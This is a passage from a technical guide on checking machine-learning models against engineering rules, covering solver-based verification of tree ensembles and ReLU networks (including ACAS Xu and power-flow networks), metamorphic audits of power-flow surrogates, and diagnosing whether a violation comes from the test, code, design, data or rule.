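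Explanations of single predictions would not have revealed the problem. At one site with groundwater at 5.65 m, the unconstrained XGBoost model gave a 91 per cent probability of spreading. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, ranked groundwater depth as the least important of the four inputs. An engineer would have seen a nearby free face, strong shaking and a steep slope, and might have found the prediction reasonable.

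### Why forcing directions cannot enforce a threshold

The two-tree model already responds to every input in the right direction, since its total never falls as the shaking gets stronger and never rises as the groundwater gets deeper or the free face more distant. It still predicts spreading when the groundwater is 5.5 m deep. A monotone constraint prevents deeper groundwater from raising the predicted risk, but it does not limit how high that risk can be at 5 m, and a nearby river can outweigh the effect of depth.

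The fully constrained EBM broke rule A for the same reason. The solver's counterexample was a site with groundwater at 5.003 m and a free face 3 m away, where the model predicted a 50.3 per cent probability of spreading. A solver returns any counterexample, not necessarily the worst one, so the largest violation may exceed what Kumar calls a thin margin. The site had a slope of 2.5 per cent and shaking of 0.46 g, while the region extends to 10.5 per cent and 0.57 g. If the constraints work as intended, the predicted risk must be at least as high at those extremes. The worst case for such a model is always at a corner of the region, so running the model once at that corner would show the size of the largest violation.

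### How much depends on the thresholds

Rule B follows from soil mechanics, but Kumar chose the thresholds in the other rules for Christchurch and advises engineers elsewhere to set their own. The exact threshold in rule A matters little, at least for the unconstrained XGBoost model, which broke the rule at all seven values Kumar tried between 3 and 6 m.

The result for Rule C is more sensitive to the exact threshold. The same model breaks the rule only on almost flat ground between 2.500 and 2.505 km from a free face, so it would apparently have passed with a threshold of 2.51 km.

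The data is little help in choosing, because only 4 training sites meet the conditions of rule C and only 1 meets those of rule D. None of these sites spread. Even if half of all such sites spread in an earthquake like this one, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of four sites would spread. The rule and the conclusion that the model is wrong there therefore rest mainly on engineering judgement.

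### Solving times

For the unconstrained XGBoost model, the solver found a counterexample to each rule within a second, and to rule C in 0.19 seconds. Kumar also ran the model on a grid of 200 values per input, or 1.6 billion points. This took 184 seconds and found no violation of rule C, because the grid's distance values were about 17 m apart and the strip is only 5 m wide. A guided search, which takes less compute than a solver, might have done better than the grid.

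Rule B takes longer to prove because it compares two runs, so the formula needs two copies of the model. The proof for the constrained XGBoost model took 480 seconds. Kumar reduced this to 0.6 seconds by checking each of the 100 trees separately. If no tree's output falls as the shaking gets stronger, their sum cannot fall either. If a tree failed this check, the rule would be neither proved nor disproved, because the other trees might compensate.

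The slowest reported check was rule C on the unconstrained EBM, whose formula is much larger. It took 1,331 seconds (about 22 minutes) and needed a more specialised solver.

### Small mistakes that spoil a proof

A solver proves properties of a formula, so the formula has to match the program that engineers will run. Kumar describes two ways the formula and the program may differ.

XGBoost adds a constant, the *base score*, to the sum of the trees and stores it separately. In the two-tree example, a base score of 0.3 would raise one of the totals for distant sites from −0.25 to 0.05. The model would then break the restricted rule, but a tester who left out the base score would wrongly conclude that they had proved the rule holds.

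The other difference is rounding. XGBoost stores numbers with 32 bits, so a threshold of 0.42 becomes about 0.419999987. The solver uses exact arithmetic, in which an input of 0.41999999 is below 0.42. XGBoost rounds this input to the same stored number as the threshold, so the input is no longer below the threshold and follows the other branch of the tree. Kumar therefore rounded the thresholds and inputs in the formula to 32 bits as well.

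Kumar ran every counterexample on the real model to confirm it. This catches false alarms but not false proofs, which produce no counterexample to run. The best protection against a false proof is to compare the formula with the model on many inputs, including some very close to the thresholds. For the EBM, Kumar compared them on 20 test sites and found agreement to within 10⁻¹². That is reassuring about the arithmetic, but 20 sites is a small sample for a formula with more than 26,000 branches.

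### Encoding or bounding a neural network

A neural network's output usually changes continuously with its inputs, so the solver cannot treat the network as a set of boxes with constant outputs. But many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which are almost as simple. Each unit computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs max(0, x), so it is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of x. Once the solver fixes which units are on, the whole network is a linear formula. However, 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

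An exact method describes each unit with a variable a that is either 0 or 1. If x must lie between a negative number L and a positive number U, the unit's output z satisfies:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ x,  z ≤ U·a,  z ≤ x − L·(1 − a)

When a is 0, the first and third inequalities force z to be 0. When a is 1, the second and fourth force z to equal x. The check is now a *mixed-integer linear program*, a standard kind of optimisation problem for which fast commercial solvers exist. If the solver can show that x never changes sign in the region, the unit is always on or always off, so the variable a is unnecessary.

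*Abstract interpretation* takes less computation because it passes a whole set of inputs through the network at once. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes the result as a set that contains every possible output but may be too large. For example, suppose a network outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x), where x lies between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding their upper bounds gives a bound of 2 on the output. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never both positive. The bound of 2 therefore proves that the output stays below 3, but not that it stays below 1.5. If the tester splits the range at zero, one term is zero in each half, so the bound falls to 1 and proves that the output stays below 1.5.

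Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple rules on ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, running time depends less on the total number of units than on how many the solver can't determine in advance to be active or inactive. A larger region leaves more units undetermined, and a rule that compares two runs of the network doubles the number of units.

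*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that the Reluplex method covers only rules built from linear combinations of variables. A limit on voltage fits this form, but a limit on the product of a predicted voltage and a predicted current does not.

A directional rule on a continuous input can sometimes be proved with a single copy of the network. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) uses a solver to find the lowest slope of the output with respect to that input. If the lowest slope is zero or more, the output never falls as the input rises. Finding the exact minimum becomes impractical at around 1,000 on-off variables, but a solver that stops early still gives a lower bound on the slope, and a bound of zero or more is enough to prove the rule.

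### Collision avoidance: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tells an aircraft that it is clear of conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which was worryingly large for certified aircraft computers. As an alternative, they trained 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, which describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft.

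Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues used their solver to check ten rules on the networks, which includes these seven:

| Situation | Rule | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 4.6 days |
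| Similar | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two rules) | The advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each rule | All proved | 11 hours |
| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | The advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proof | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation | The advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
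| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | The advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The other three rules each applied to one network, and the solver proved all three. Across all ten rules, the solver found 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and it timed out 5 times.

Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 showed acceptable behaviour. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so an aircraft that has just been advised to turn may keep receiving that advice even when the other aircraft is far away. The rule had left out this case. In the remaining counterexample, the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

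The solver avoided checking most on-off patterns by trying to repair inconsistent units before splitting the problem into cases. For one of the rules about an aircraft directly ahead, it needed 52,080 splits across 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network.

Katz and colleagues computed their proofs in floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been too slow. To limit rounding error, they measured the accumulated error at intervals and recalculated when it exceeded 10⁻⁶. They state that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

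### Measuring how much of the region breaks a rule

In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a doctoral thesis with Airbus, Vidot (2022) determines where and how widely a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance breaks a rule. The rule is that the estimated distance must not get shorter when the brakes deteriorate and nothing else changes. The network has 59 ReLU units and 15 inputs, ten of which describe the state of the four brakes. Each brake is normal, altered, in emergency mode, burst or released, in order of increasing deterioration.

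The slope method does not suit brake states because they are separate categories. The network's outputs for "normal" and "altered" could be in the right order even if its output dips at some meaningless point between them. Vidot therefore puts two copies of the network into the formula, one for the better brakes and one for the worse.

The method divides the input space into parts and uses a solver to check whether any pair of inputs in each part breaks the rule. If none does, the rule holds throughout that part. Otherwise, the solver checks whether any pair obeys the rule. If none does, the rule fails throughout the part. If some do, the part is mixed, and the method divides it further and repeats the checks. The parts where the rule fails throughout give a lower bound on the affected share of the space, and adding the mixed parts gives an upper bound.

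| Round | Parts in the division | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

The analysis took less than ten hours on a laptop. It showed that the network breaks the rule in 1.39 to 1.61 per cent of the input space, and it located the regions where this happens. An aircraft could then switch to a conventional calculation whenever its inputs fall in one of those regions.

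Like the violation counts from a search, the percentage is not a failure rate, because a case with four burst brakes counts as much as one with four normal brakes, however likely each is. It also does not show how far wrong the predicted distance is. Vidot proposes measuring the size of the violations as a next step.

In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (2024), Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues expect that future regulations may require formal checks of such directional rules.

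### Remaining-life estimates

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied where formal methods could support the approval of learned models, particularly neural networks. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports the results. The practical case was a model that estimates the *remaining useful life* of equipment (how long it can stay in service before it fails).

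An obvious directional rule for such a model is that signs of greater wear must not lengthen the predicted life. Stating this rule for a solver takes care because a remaining-life model typically reads a recent history of measurements. Twenty readings from each of five sensors make 100 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu. Wear also affects many readings together, as a climb changes both altitude and outside temperature, so the tester has to define a realistic pattern of wear and let the solver vary its size.

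Collins has also used proofs to bound a model's error directly. Its method, presented in a talk hosted by the software company MathWorks, divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the error stays below a threshold at every point in each one. This check is stronger than a domain rule because it compares the model with the function the model is meant to approximate. The method is for models with few inputs. If the tester divides each input's range into ten, five inputs give 100,000 regions, but 100 inputs give 10¹⁰⁰.

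### Worst-case limits for power-flow networks

A solver can also find the worst violation in a region. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, did this for neural networks that compute how much power each generator on a grid should produce. They trained networks with 150 ReLU units for seven grids, letting each load vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. They then compared the largest violation in 100,000 sampled cases with the largest the solver found. The figures below are in megawatts, averaged over five networks per grid.

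| Connection points in the grid | Generator limits: worst in samples | Generator limits: worst from solver | Line limits: worst in samples | Line limits: worst from solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the grid with 118 points, the networks' average error was only 0.31 per cent of the generators' range, but the solver found a case in which a generator would exceed its limits by 998 MW, nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum demand. The largest violation in the samples was 149 MW. The solver produced the loads that cause the 998 MW violation, so the figure is not the result of a loose bound, and anyone can check it by running the network on those loads.

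The worst cases were at the edges of the input region. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed each load's range to 68–92 per cent of its maximum, the worst cases on three of the grids fell to less than a fifth of their original size. Developers can therefore reduce the worst case by training a network on a wider range than they will use it for. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) penalised violations during training, which reduced the worst generator violations by at least 25 per cent.

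A shortcut weakens the claim that nothing worse can happen. To save time, Venzke and colleagues treated a unit as permanently on or off if it had been so in every sampled case, which applied to 56.5 per cent of the units. An input outside the samples could still switch one of these units, and the solver would not have considered that input. The violations it found are real, but the worst possible violation could be larger. The proof that the networks for the 57-point grid never overload a line depends on the same shortcut. A strict proof would fix a unit only where calculated bounds show that it cannot switch.

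On a laptop, the solver took an average of 3.4 minutes to calculate bounds for the units and 1.4 minutes to find the worst violations. Finding how far the network's answer could be from the optimal one was harder, because the formula also has to describe the optimal solution. This took 26 minutes for the 118-point grid, and the solver did not finish within three hours for the grids with 162 and 300 points. All of these networks use a simplified, linear model of the grid. The full alternating-current equations are nonlinear, so they do not fit this method directly.

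### What solvers can handle in 2026

In 2017, solvers were checking networks of 300 units. According to *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, specialised solvers can now check some rules on networks with up to millions of units. General-purpose proof assistants, in which a person guides the proof, have handled networks with only a few hundred. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex method to convolutional networks, which are often used to process images. For tree models, Kumar cites a method that handles 800 trees.

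A solver that can handle a network with millions of units may still be unable to check a particular engineering rule. Much of the research concerns tiny changes around a single input, where most units stay either on or off. Many more units can switch when a rule must hold across a whole operating range, and Vidot notes that exact methods were still mainly used on shallow networks in 2022. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the annual contest between solvers, in which eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The contest uses standard file formats for networks and rules, so a tester can try several solvers on the same problem.

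Engineers write rules in units such as metres or degrees, but networks usually receive inputs rescaled to a range such as 0 to 1, so the rule must also be converted before a solver can check it. Daggitt and colleagues give the example of a controller that keeps a car on the road in a crosswind. One condition in its rule is that the car's sensor places it within 3.25 m of the road's centre. The network receives positions between −4 and 4 m as numbers between 0 and 1, so the solver needs the limits 0.09375 and 0.90625. If a tester makes a mistake converting these by hand, the solver can correctly prove the wrong rule. Their tool, Vehicle, lets the tester write the rule in metres and converts it automatically.

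## Finding the cause of a violation

A violation shows that a model's output conflicts with a rule, but not why. The cause may be in the test, the code that prepares the inputs, the model's design, its training data or the rule itself, and each needs a different fix. For example, if a tester retrains a model to remove violations caused by a bug in the code, the bug remains and may cause other errors.

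The table gives an order for the checks. The early ones are cheap and can make the later ones unnecessary.

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the violation on the same machine, then on another | The deviation disappears or changes a lot | Random elements in the model, or a difference in hardware or numerical software |
| 2. Confirm that the rule applied to this case | A precondition fails, or a trusted solver breaks the rule on the same inputs | The test |
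| 3. Compare the numbers that the preprocessing code passes to the model | Numbers that should match already differ | The preprocessing code |
| 4. Run an untrained copy of the model | The copy breaks the rule too | The design, which does not enforce the rule |
| | Only the trained model breaks the rule | What the model learned |
| 5. Inspect the training data near the case | There are few records, or the records themselves break the rule | A gap, an error or a misleading pattern in the data |
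| 6. Question the rule | An expert can describe a healthy system that breaks it | The rule |

Check 6, which tests whether the rule is true at all, comes last because deleting the rule is the easiest way to make a violation disappear. Check 2 tests only whether the rule covered the case, using admission conditions such as those of Li and colleagues.

### An audit of power-flow models

Peng and Nair ran most of these checks in their audit, *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*. The audited models choose generator outputs and voltages so that a power grid meets demand at the lowest cost. The file describing a grid contains many arbitrary choices, such as how to number the *buses* (the grid's connection points). Peng and Nair defined thirteen relations that each rewrite the file without changing the grid it describes, so the model's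 answer should stay the same.

The tests covered 17 configurations. Two of them, Microsoft's GridSFM-Open and Argonne National Laboratory's LUMINA-2M, are trained models that anyone can download. The other 15 are untrained networks, most of them built to examine a single design choice. All 17 failed at least the same six relations. The table shows these six and two others.

| Change to the file | Configurations that failed |
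|---|---|
| Measure voltage angles from a different bus | 17 of 17 |
| Reorder the disconnected parts of a grid and change their reference buses | 17 of 17 |
| Rescale the listed nominal voltages, which the equations in this format do not use | 17 of 17 |
| Split a load or generator into two equal halves | 17 of 17 |
| Record a fixed load as a generator with negative output | 17 of 17 |
| Add a device that neither produces nor consumes power | 17 of 17 |
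| Renumber the buses | 8 of 17 |
| Reorder the rows in a table of lines | 2 of 17 |

### Ruling out a mistake in the test

Before comparing two predictions, the tester has to translate the second one back into the terms of the first. Peng and Nair call this translation the *output map*. Suppose a grid has three buses, and the rewritten file lists them in the order 3, 1, 2. The predicted voltages here are invented:

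| Row in the rewritten file | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus that the row describes | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Predicted voltage | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The output map restores the voltages to the order of buses 1, 2 and 3, giving 1.00, 0.98 and 1.02. If the model predicted the same three values from the original file, it passes. A tester who forgot the map and compared the predictions row by row would find differences of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04 and report a false violation.

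Other relations need other maps. When the reference bus changes, the map subtracts the voltage angle at one common bus from all the others, because only differences between voltage angles have physical meaning. When the rewritten file splits a generator in two, the map adds the two outputs.

Algebra shows that each relation is valid under stated conditions, but the code that rewrites the files could still contain a mistake. To check the code, Peng and Nair gave original and rewritten files to a conventional solver. In one set of controls, on grids with 14 and 500 buses, the solver converged on all 162 pairs of files. They accepted a relation on a grid only if the two costs agreed to within one part in a billion and the two solutions matched closely. Of the 18 combinations of grid and relation, 17 passed. They left out the other, splitting a device on the 14-bus grid, because the costs differed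 by about seven parts in a billion.

On a much larger grid, with 4,661 buses, reordering the rows or reversing a line's direction changed the solver's own answer by more than the limit. Peng and Nair treat this as a property of the solver, not of the learned models. The power-flow problem can have several valid solutions, and a solver may reach a different one from a different starting file. A violation in this audit therefore proves that the model's answer depends on how the file is written, but both predictions may still be physically valid.

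Rounding cannot explain most of the failures. The threshold was an average difference of 10⁻⁶ in any of the four types of output. When Peng and Nair made it a thousand times looser, every configuration still failed at least four relations. However, they did not systematically repeat the runs on different processors or at different numerical precision, so failures close to the threshold could have a numerical cause. This gap in check 1 mattered in the retraining test.

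### Tracing a violation through the preprocessing code

Before GridSFM's neural network runs, preprocessing code uses the grid file to calculate features, such as each bus's electrical distance from certain landmark buses. An error could therefore arise in this code, in the network or in both.

To find the cause of a violation, Peng and Nair ran the model on an original file and its rewritten version and saved the intermediate values from both runs. They then copied values from the original run into the rewritten run, matching bus to bus and line to line, and ran the rest of the network. If the two predictions then agreed, the difference must have entered through the values that were replaced.

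In one case on the 500-bus grid, renumbering the buses produced a difference of 30.48 on this test's scale. Copying the features of the buses and of the grid's closed loops reduced it only to 30.47. Also copying the table that records which lines belong to which loop reduced it to 0.00005. Most of the difference therefore arose before the data reached the network, and removing it required copying the table. Because the features had already been copied, the test does not show whether copying the table alone would have been enough.

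The source code contains four possible causes:

- **An indexing bug.** When the code joins the lists of lines and transformers, it counts the lists instead of their entries. In a grid with 400 lines, the first transformer should be number 401, but this error would make it number 2.
- **Landmarks chosen by number.** The code selects up to 64 landmark buses partly by their position in the file, so renumbering can change the selection.
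- **The sign of a tiny flow.** The code records the direction of the flow on a line as plus or minus. When the flow is almost zero, rounding decides the sign.
- **Loops that depend on row order.** A grid's loops can be described in many equivalent ways, and the order of the rows determines which description the code picks.

Each fault has a possible repair, such as treating flows below some small limit as zero, but nobody has yet tested a repaired version. The network learned from the faulty features and may have adapted to them, so a developer who corrects the code should also retrain the network and check its accuracy. The repairs may not be enough, because a substantial difference remained under some other relations after the same substitutions.

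This kind of tracing requires access to the code and its intermediate values. A tester who has only the finished program can confirm a violation but has to ask the supplier to find the cause.

### Comparing the model with an untrained copy

An untrained copy of the model has the same preprocessing and design but random weights. If the copy breaks an invariance rule, the design does not guarantee that rule. If it passes, the design may still not guarantee the rule, because the tests may have missed a counterexample.

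Peng and Nair compared each of the two released models with three untrained copies on five grids. The table shows the typical difference between the two predictions on the grid where that difference was largest. The threshold is 0.000001.

| Change to the file | GridSFM, trained | GridSFM, untrained | LUMINA, trained | LUMINA, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renumber the buses | 0.279 | 0.010–0.014 | Below threshold | Below threshold |
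| Reverse the direction of a line | 0.326 | 0.013–0.037 | 0.299 | 0.005–0.009 |
| Change the reference bus | 0.438 | 0.008–0.011 | 0.182 | 0.0002–0.008 |
| Add a device that does nothing | 0.104 | 0.002–0.008 | 0.023 | 0.0009–0.002 |

For all thirteen relations, the trained and untrained versions fell on the same side of the threshold. Since the failures were present before training, they can be explained without a flaw in the training data.

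Training usually made the differences larger, typically by a factor of 7.5 for GridSFM and 6.2 for LUMINA. An untrained network can return nearly the same output for any input, which makes it look consistent even though it is useless. The increase therefore does not mean that training damaged the models.

Comparing two untrained networks that differ in one component can narrow down the cause further. One network passed the bus-renumbering test until Peng and Nair added coordinates that describe each bus's position in the grid. These coordinates are *eigenvectors* of a matrix that records which buses are connected. If a list of numbers v is an eigenvector, so is −v, and the order in which the file numbers the buses can affect which one the software returns. Renumbering the buses therefore changed the added coordinates, and the network failed the test.

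An untrained copy is less informative about directional rules, because nobody expects a network with random weights to predict that a heavier aircraft needs a larger angle of attack. A copy trained on artificial data that obeys the rule is a more useful comparison. The tester should suspect the code or the training method if this copy still breaks the rule, and the original data if it doesn't.

### Implied cost and the retraining test

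To see whether these differences matter in practice, Peng and Nair calculated what GridSFM's proposed generator outputs would cost. Reordering rows in the file changed the cost by a median of 23 per cent of the solver's cost. Adding a second, disconnected grid to the file changed the cost for the first grid by 50 per cent, and rearranging disconnected parts and their reference buses changed it by 51 per cent. The other ten relations changed it by less than 8 per cent. These predictions break the grid's physical limits, so no grid could run on them, and the percentages measure the model's sensitivity rather than the money an operator would lose.

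They then tested whether training on rewritten files would make models more consistent. They trained four kinds of network on 2,000 cases from the 500-bus grid, once with the ordinary files and once with about half of the files rewritten. Three of the four are variants of the same *graph network*, which passes information between connected buses.

| Network | Change in error on rewritten files | Change in the median difference between predictions |
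|---|---|---|
| Graph network | +3% | −30% |
| Graph network with eigenvector coordinates | −87% | −16% |
| Graph network with coordinates from random walks on the grid | −1% | −36% |
| LUMINA | −42% | −71% |

All four networks became more consistent, but the median differences were still 563 to 1,260 times the threshold. The networks also did worse on some relations. In the network with eigenvector coordinates, for example, adding a device that does nothing caused a 29 per cent larger difference than before. Every prediction still broke the grid's physical limits, and the effect on other grids was mixed.

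The 87 per cent reduction in error is also misleading. In this test, the ordinary version of the network with eigenvector coordinates had an average error of 0.0998 on unaltered files, but in a separate test on the same grid, its error was 0.0125. Peng and Nair traced most of the discrepancy to the *eigensolver*, the routine that calculates the eigenvectors. Training and the separate test used a routine on a graphics processor, while this test used a different one on an ordinary processor. Both routines give valid eigenvectors, but their signs can differ.

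They confirmed this by running the same trained networks on the same 200 cases and changing only the eigensolver:

| Version | Error with the eigensolver used in training | Error with the other eigensolver |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary files | 0.0125 | 0.0885 |
| Trained with rewritten files | 0.0125 | 0.0128 |

With the original eigensolver, the original and retrained networks were equally accurate. Most of the apparent gain came from the retrained network being less sensitive to a change of numerical software. That is useful if the network will run on different machines, but using the same eigensolver throughout would also have avoided the problem. A second run on the training hardware would have revealed the cause before anyone credited the retraining.

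### Violations that come from the training data

If the code and the design are sound, the next thing to check is the training data around the violation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. Its model is a forerunner of the explainable boosting machines in the earthquake study, so an expert can check each input's curve for signs of trouble.

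One curve shows the risk falling above the age of 100, which would break a rule that risk does not fall with age. The likely cause is a lack of data, since very few of the patients were older than 95. The uncertainty at those ages is wide enough for the true risk to be flat.

Another problem is that the hospitals recorded a heart rate of 0 for 91 per cent of patients, meaning that the rate was normal or that nobody measured it. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A tester who did not know what 0 meant might raise the heart rate from 0 to 20 and expect the risk to fall, although the change replaces a presumably normal rate with a dangerously low one.

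The best-known violation in this data has a different cause. The model predicts that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In a 1990s project, a program that learns readable rules had produced the same pattern. Doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

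An invented example shows how this can happen even if asthma is dangerous under every kind of care:

| | Share in intensive care | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| No asthma | 10% | 3% | 12% | 11.1% |

Patients with asthma die more often than other patients who receive the same kind of care, but less often overall, because nearly all of them receive the better care. A model whose inputs include asthma but not the kind of care will learn the overall pattern. Its held-out error will be low, because care was assigned the same way in the held-out data.

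The model has learned an *association*, which describes what tends to occur together in the records. Someone deciding on treatment needs to know the *causal effect*, which is what would happen if they changed the treatment. The 6.5 per cent is P(death | asthma). The risk of death for a patient with asthma who is given only ordinary care is P(death | asthma, do(ordinary care)), where "do" means that someone sets the treatment instead of observing what patients received. In the example this risk is 20 per cent, if the few patients with asthma who received ordinary care were no healthier than the rest.

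Whether the asthma pattern is a defect therefore depends on the model's purpose. The pattern would help predict how many patients will die if hospitals keep treating them as before. However, the 1990s project was meant to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home. A model with this pattern would have classified asthma patients as suitable for home treatment, even though earlier asthma patients had survived because they were in intensive care.

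Engineering data can mislead in the same way. If crews inspect a weak type of bearing more often, it may appear in the records to last longer than a strong one. A model of blood glucose can learn that insulin raises it, because patients inject insulin when they eat. To check for such a pattern, a tester can ask whether anyone acted on the input before the outcome occurred.

More data of the same kind will not correct the pattern. Caruana and colleagues list several repairs, including removing asthma from the inputs, retraining without asthma patients, and editing the asthma term by hand. If asthma is removed from the inputs, others, such as wheezing, may still carry some of the same information.

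The 1990s project could have repaired its neural networks for asthma, but it rejected them because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have appeared to be at low risk because they received better care. The simpler model the team chose was much less accurate on one dataset, scoring 0.77 against the neural network's 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A directional rule about asthma would have exposed the pattern in a neural network, but only if somebody had thought to write it. In their own model, Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the earlier project had not noticed, and they suspect that better care was again the cause.

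### The liver transplant score

In 2018 the United Kingdom began using a Transplant Benefit Score to decide which patient to offer a donated liver. The score is a patient's predicted survival with a transplant minus their predicted survival without one. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) reported that the algorithm could predict longer survival for a patient who develops cancer.

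In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) turned this into the directional rule that a cancer diagnosis must not lengthen predicted survival without a transplant. They simulated 1,000 patients without cancer, with ages spread evenly from 30 to 80, then added a cancer diagnosis to each and compared the predictions.

A real cancer may change more than the inputs that describe the tumour, so Cheon and colleagues repeated the test under three assumptions. Under the first, only the tumour inputs change. Under the second, blood test results such as sodium change too. Under the third, some patients also develop kidney problems or go into hospital. After a statistical correction for running three tests, they flagged a patient if the model broke the rule under at least one assumption.

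The audit flagged almost all patients under 39, 12 per cent of those between 40 and 59, and 74 per cent of those over 60. The figure for the middle group depends heavily on which of three assumptions the audit uses. Before the correction, the model broke the rule for about 10 per cent of this group when the blood tests were assumed to change, but for more than half under each of the other two assumptions. Worse blood tests probably shorten the predicted survival and hide part of the error.

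The exact shares are also doubtful because the printed settings are inconsistent. For each patient, the audit tried 30 versions of the cancer and aimed to show that the prediction moved in the right direction in fewer than 1 per cent of such versions. By the study's own formula, this takes at least 299 versions. With 30, even if a patient's prediction moved the wrong way every time, the audit could show only that it moves the right way in fewer than about 10 per cent of versions.

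The cause of the violations is clearer than their frequency. The score uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, and nothing in the design ensures that a patient's predicted survival falls when the calculation switches from the non-cancer model to the cancer model. The pair could break the rule even if each model were accurate for its own group. The data may also contribute, because patients without cancer usually need a transplant for liver failure, while some patients with cancer join the list with a liver that still works fairly well.

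Cheon and colleagues conclude that the violations implicitly give cancer patients lower priority, because a longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score. This is plausible, but the audit tested only one half of the score, the predicted survival without a transplant. A cancer diagnosis also changes the other half, the predicted survival with a transplant, so the audit does not show whether a given patient's total score would fall, or by how much.

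The scheme as a whole met its aims in its first two years. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after a transplant did not get worse. But an average over all patients can improve even while the score treats one group badly.

When a tester can't tell which input is responsible for a result, they can relax the test's restrictions one at a time. Cheon and colleagues did this with a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again. For 5,084 people, the prediction appeared to stay the same even if the test cleared their criminal record. Many of these predictions changed when the test could also change the person's age at release or history of drug abuse. The model was therefore relying on those two inputs more than on the criminal record.

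### Questioning the rule

Sometimes a flaw in the rule causes the violation. In the ACAS Xu study of collision avoidance, 35 of the 36 counterexamples showed acceptable behaviour, because the rule did not account for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice.

Duque-Torres and colleagues tried to partly automate this decision by searching a log of test results for conditions associated with failure. They used a small calculator that includes the adding program from the earlier example. For subtraction, the search correctly found that multiplying both numbers by the same constant greater than one increased the result exactly when the first number was larger than the second.

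If a relation fails on every input, the method classifies it as unsuitable for the program. This worked for the calculator. For example, adding the same nonzero constant to both numbers leaves their difference unchanged but always changes their sum, so the relation suits subtraction but not addition. However, the calculator contained no bugs, so the experiment could not show whether the method can distinguish a bug from an unsuitable relation. A person checks for obvious faults before relations are classified, but few faults in a learned model are obvious.

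In the power-flow audit, six relations failed in all 17 configurations. A tester who assumed that universal failure meant a bad rule would have discarded all six. But the algebra and the solver controls had already shown that the relations were valid, and the failures came from a weakness the models shared.

If several models break the same rule, that is poor evidence against the rule, especially if the models have similar designs or learned from the same data. Results from a trusted solver or measurements that break the rule by more than the tolerance are better evidence. Without either, the tester needs an expert who can describe a real situation in which a healthy system would break the rule. For example, boiling water breaks the rule that more heat makes water hotter. The tester can then add the missing condition to the rule and run the test again. If nobody can describe such a situation,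 the tester should keep the rule and report the violation as unexplained.

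## Training a model to obey the rules, and testing it afterwards

If the test, the code and the rule are all sound, the developers have to change the model. There are four ways to do this:

| Repair | Form | What it guarantees | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add data | Train on extra examples from the region where the model failed | Nothing beyond those examples | Accuracy elsewhere, if the new examples outweigh the old ones |
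| Penalise violations | Minimise prediction error + λ × violation | Nothing | Accuracy, if λ is large or the data conflicts with the rule |
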